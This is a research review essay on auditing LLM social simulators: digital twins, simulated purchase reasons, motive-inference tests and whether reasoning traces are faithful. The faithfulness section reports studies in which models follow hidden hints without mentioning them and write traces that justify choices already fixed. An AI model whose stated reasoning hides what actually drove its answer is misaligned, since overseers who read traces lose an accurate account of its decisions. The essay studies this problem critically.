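In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) compared simulated reasons directly with human ones. They showed 94 women in India descriptions of three sunscreens: an Ayurvedic one at 499 rupees, one formulated by a dermatologist at 699 and a Korean one at 1,299. Each woman rated from 1 to 5 how likely she was to buy each product and then wrote why, which gave 282 ratings with reasons.

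Language models sorted the written reasons into seven kinds, including price, trust in the evidence, safety and how well the product suited a daily routine. A reason counted as +1 if it supported buying, −1 if it blocked buying and 0 if the woman didn't mention it. Price could be +1 for someone who thought a product good value and −1 for someone who thought it too expensive. The sorting models had no access to the ratings and were instructed not to record a reason just because the product had that feature.

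Pandey and Jajoo then fitted a formula to predict each rating from the woman's background, her sunscreen habits and the product's features. For women whose answers were not used to fit it, the average error was 0.863 points. Adding the reasons cut this to 0.625. When the formula already included how believable and distinctive each woman found the product, adding the reasons cut the error from 0.717 to 0.564.

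Part of this gain may be circular, because the women gave their reasons after their ratings. Someone who has just chosen 2 may look for an objection to justify it, and the formula can then predict the low rating from that objection. Pandey and Jajoo left out comments that only restated an intention to buy, but "too expensive" also signals a low rating, even if price wasn't the woman's reason for it. Asking some women for their thoughts before they gave a rating would show how much of the gain remains.

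Next, the researchers gave a language model each woman's background and habits, the product description and the list of seven kinds of reason, but none of her comments or ratings. They asked it to predict which reasons she would give. They tried this on 30 cases chosen for their difficulty, and put different sets of reasons into the same formula.

| Reasons put into the formula | Average error on the 30 hard cases |
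|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.278 |
| None | 1.760 |
| Reasons from a randomly chosen response | 1.853 |
| Generated by the model | 2.276 |

The generated reasons were worse than no reasons. With only 30 cases, the exact figures could easily differ in another sample, but the errors were alike in that the model repeated the product's selling points. One woman doubted that plant ingredients could protect her skin. Her comment counts as two objections, one to the natural ingredients and one to the evidence. A model that relies on the product description may instead list the natural ingredients and the product's suitability for Indian skin as reasons to buy.

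A simplified formula shows why this produces a larger error than leaving the reasons out. Suppose every prediction starts at 3 and each reason moves it up or down by 0.6. The woman's rating is 2. Her two objections give a prediction of 1.8, which is off by 0.2. Using no reasons gives 3, which is off by 1, and the two selling points give 4.2, which is off by 2.2.

The model also listed too many reasons. It listed about 63 per cent of the kinds of reason the women had given, but only 21 per cent of the kinds it listed were ones they had given. The long lists may have made the comparison somewhat unfair, because the formula was fitted to data from people who mention few reasons and could give extreme predictions when it received many. The women's own reasons also had an advantage because they wrote them after the rating. That explains some of the lead those reasons had over the generated ones,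 but not why predictions were worse with the generated reasons than with no reasons.

In another version, a model read what the woman had written about the other two products, then answered as a sceptic, as a balanced shopper and as an enthusiast. Picking the best of these answers after seeing her real answer gave much better predictions than averaging them. Pandey and Jajoo take this as a sign that the model can produce the right response but can't identify it. This is weak evidence, since picking the best of several guesses in this way would help even if the guesses were random. Methods that had to choose without seeing her answer did about as well as averaging.

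### Twins that explain themselves

*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether digital twins predict better when they reason like the people they represent. An AI interviewer questioned 139 homeowners about buying windows and doors, and the researchers built a twin from each interview. Each person and their twin then rated two advertising mailers and two commercials, ranked two sets of three marketing claims, and explained their answers. A language model scored, from 0 to 4, how closely the twin's explanation followed the person's logic and priorities.

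Each extra point on this score was associated with ratings about a third of a point closer on a five-point scale and, in the rankings, with about one more correctly ordered pair of claims in every two sets. Both figures account for how much of the person's explanation the interview had already covered.

This doesn't establish that better reasoning led to better predictions. A twin that correctly guesses that someone disliked a commercial will also write a critical explanation, which the scoring model may count as similar reasoning. The scores also had no clear relation to a second measure, which compared the meaning of the two explanations mathematically, so at least one of the measures probably doesn't capture what researchers want to know.

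Twins were also more analytical than people. On a scale from 0 (intuitive) to 4 (analytical), people's explanations of the mailers averaged 1.31 and the twins' averaged 2.18. People tended to react to what they saw or heard, while twins drew on facts about the person from the interview. But this difference in style accounted for only a modest part of the mismatch in reasoning.

Even a person's own explanation did not fully reveal how they rated an item. When Deng and colleagues gave twins what the person had written about the item they had to predict, the average error on ratings fell only from about 0.85 points to 0.74, although the rankings improved much more. Someone who writes that a commercial's testimonials stood out may have given it a 3 or a 5.

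### Motives fixed in advance

Researchers can't look up a real person's true motive to check a model's guess. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants*, avoid this problem by using invented characters. In their system, Fuse, language models play the characters, and the designers give one of them a hidden motive. For example, a new volunteer coordinator called Caleb may be eager to learn, or may want a colleague's job. After several scenes, the colleague tells an AI assistant what happened, and the assistant has to infer Caleb's motive from this account.

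Groups of ten people who read the events identified the motive by majority vote in 97 per cent of cases. The majority was right in 88 per cent of cases when people read only the colleague's first message. None of the 12 models tested got more than 81 per cent right from that message, although some were nearly perfect when they read the events directly.

Models were also more easily misled than people by the person telling the story. When the account leaned towards the wrong motive, the human majority lost 3.6 points on a 100-point score that gives partial credit for declining to answer. The eight models that usually chose a motive instead of declining lost 6.9 to 12.5 points. In one case Caleb was sincere, but the colleague called his praise excessive, and Grok 4.5 described his deference as "a classic ingratiation tactic". A health worker who believes women ignore calls out of indifference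 could mislead a model in the same way when describing missed calls.

Fuse is a good test of whether models can recognise a motive that shows in behaviour, because its designers chose clear-cut cases and checked that people could solve them. Those choices also make it a poor test of whether models can interpret silence, since a frightened employee and a bored one may behave identically. The hidden motives are also instructions given to a language model that plays the characters. People recognised these motives, so the characters must have acted them out clearly, but real rivals may be better at hiding what they want.

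### Does the trace reflect the model's own process?

The main objection to using traces is that a model may choose an action for one reason and give a different one in the trace. A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Researchers often test this by slipping a hint about the answer into a question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites several studies in which models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it. Similarly, a simulated teenager might delete a post because the prompt describes a shy person, while the trace discusses indiscreet friends.

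A model's answer can also be fixed well before it appears in the reasoning trace. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports this for nine models on seven sets of reasoning problems. The most common mismatch was reasoning text that continued after the answer was fixed.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, move around a grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model explicitly stated a decision, its preference had almost always settled earlier, typically by more than 500 tokens (fragments of words).

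The first half of the trace seems to matter more. The model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and the probability of its final choice rose from 0.35 near the start to 0.92 in the last quarter. A researcher who reads only the last sentences of a trace may therefore be reading a justification of a choice the model had already made.

Some evidence is more favourable. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than others, though the study tested only one kind of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites findings that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs the reasoning to do the task. This is less reassuring for simulations of people than for mathematics. A model may need to write down the steps to finish a long calculation, but it can probably predict that a shy teenager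 will delete a post without writing down any reasoning. Faithfulness on hard problems is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness in a simulation. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses traces as evidence test whether they represent the model's decision process and report the result. This seems the minimum for a study of simulated motives.

### What editing a reason can test

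Kim and Boggust suggest changing a reason in the trace and checking whether the action changes appropriately. Suppose a simulated teenager deletes a draft, and the trace includes the reason "two friends might screenshot this". If a researcher replaces that with "these friends keep secrets" and the teenager posts the draft, the action depended on that sentence. If the teenager still deletes it, the sentence may have had no influence.

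An action that stays the same after the reasoning trace is edited doesn't prove that the trace is irrelevant. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), researchers inserted a plausible but wrong argument into 400 choices between actions in a text-based household. The original model followed the argument 82 per cent of the time, but after training in judging actions, it did so only 28 per cent of the time. The trained model's accuracy fell from 86.5 to about 81 per cent when it had to choose without reasoning, so it was still using its own reasoning. It had probably learned to reject bad arguments.

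An action that changes when the reasoning is edited can also mislead. When Okcu and colleagues moved reasoning from one decision into another, the forced choices followed the transplanted text. A model that acts on whatever argument is in its trace would pass the editing test with almost any reason, including one it would never have produced.

Even a perfect editing test would compare the model only with itself. Suppose a real teenager deletes a post because her friends might pass it on. The table shows four simulated teenagers who also delete it.

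| Reason stated in the trace | What the simulated action depends on | Faithful to the model? | Resembles the real teenager's reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends might pass it on | How discreet the friends are | Yes | Yes |
| Friends might pass it on | The word "shy" in the description | No | Yes |
| The post is boring | How interesting the post is | Yes | No |
| The post is boring | The word "shy" in the description | No | No |

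Editing the stated reason can reveal that the word "shy" was responsible for the simulated action. But it can't show whether a simulation that responds to discreet friends is better than one that responds to boredom, because in both simulations the action changes with the stated reason. Only evidence from teenagers can settle that, such as interviews or an experiment that gives some of them a smaller audience.

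How much faithfulness matters depends on the use. A researcher looking for possible reasons to ask about in interviews can learn from a trace that mentions the friends, even if the model was responding to the word "shy". Someone forecasting the effect of a smaller audience can't rely on that simulation, because the simulated teenager would still be shy and keep deleting posts.

### Comparing traces with human thoughts

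A reasoning trace may be unlike human thinking even when the answer is right. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with ten students who thought aloud while solving chemistry problems. The researchers told the model to act as a novice and continue from what a student had just said. After a student said only "Two atoms", the model wrote out a complete solution. Its remarks were longer than the students' and followed more closely from what came before, especially when it had more information about the problem. It also overestimated how often students would get the next step right.

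Borchers and colleagues used a short prompt and an older model, and they expect training on real students' thoughts to help. Their comparison doesn't measure faithfulness, which is whether the model relied on the steps it wrote. The model might have relied on every step and still have reasoned quite differently from a novice. Similarly, a trace in which an employee calmly weighs the risk of dismissal may poorly represent someone who feels uneasy and says nothing.

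Such comparisons need records of what people thought at the time, and these are scarce. *OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) recorded what 51 Amazon customers saw and did over four weeks. After certain actions, a pop-up sometimes asked the customer to explain. This produced 604 reasons for 28,904 actions, or about one for every 48. The customers answered while their memories were fresh. But only actions triggered the pop-up, so customers who considered a product and did nothing were never asked why, which limits the method's use for studying inaction.

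*Customer-R1* (2025), which used a smaller version of the same data, filled the gaps by using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write reasons that fit what customers had already done. Such reasons may help to train a model that predicts clicks. But if researchers scored a simulation against them, they would be measuring its agreement with another model.

### Using reasons to keep people silent

A better understanding of why people hold back could also harm them. Kim and Boggust warn that if a platform learned which features turn fear of judgement into self-censorship, it could make posting safer or suppression more efficient. Similarly, if a study finds that temporary staff stay quiet because they fear losing their next contract, a manager could use the finding to protect them, or to discourage complaints by hiring more people on short contracts.

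Kim and Boggust propose giving the affected communities a say in what researchers collect, how they store it and what others may use it for. This would be most useful for interviews and stored triples, which could otherwise expose people who privately criticise an employer or a government. It would do less to control simulations, because an employer could run one without collecting anything from its staff. The simulated reasons might well be wrong, but that would give staff only limited protection, since a general threat can silence people whatever each of them fears.
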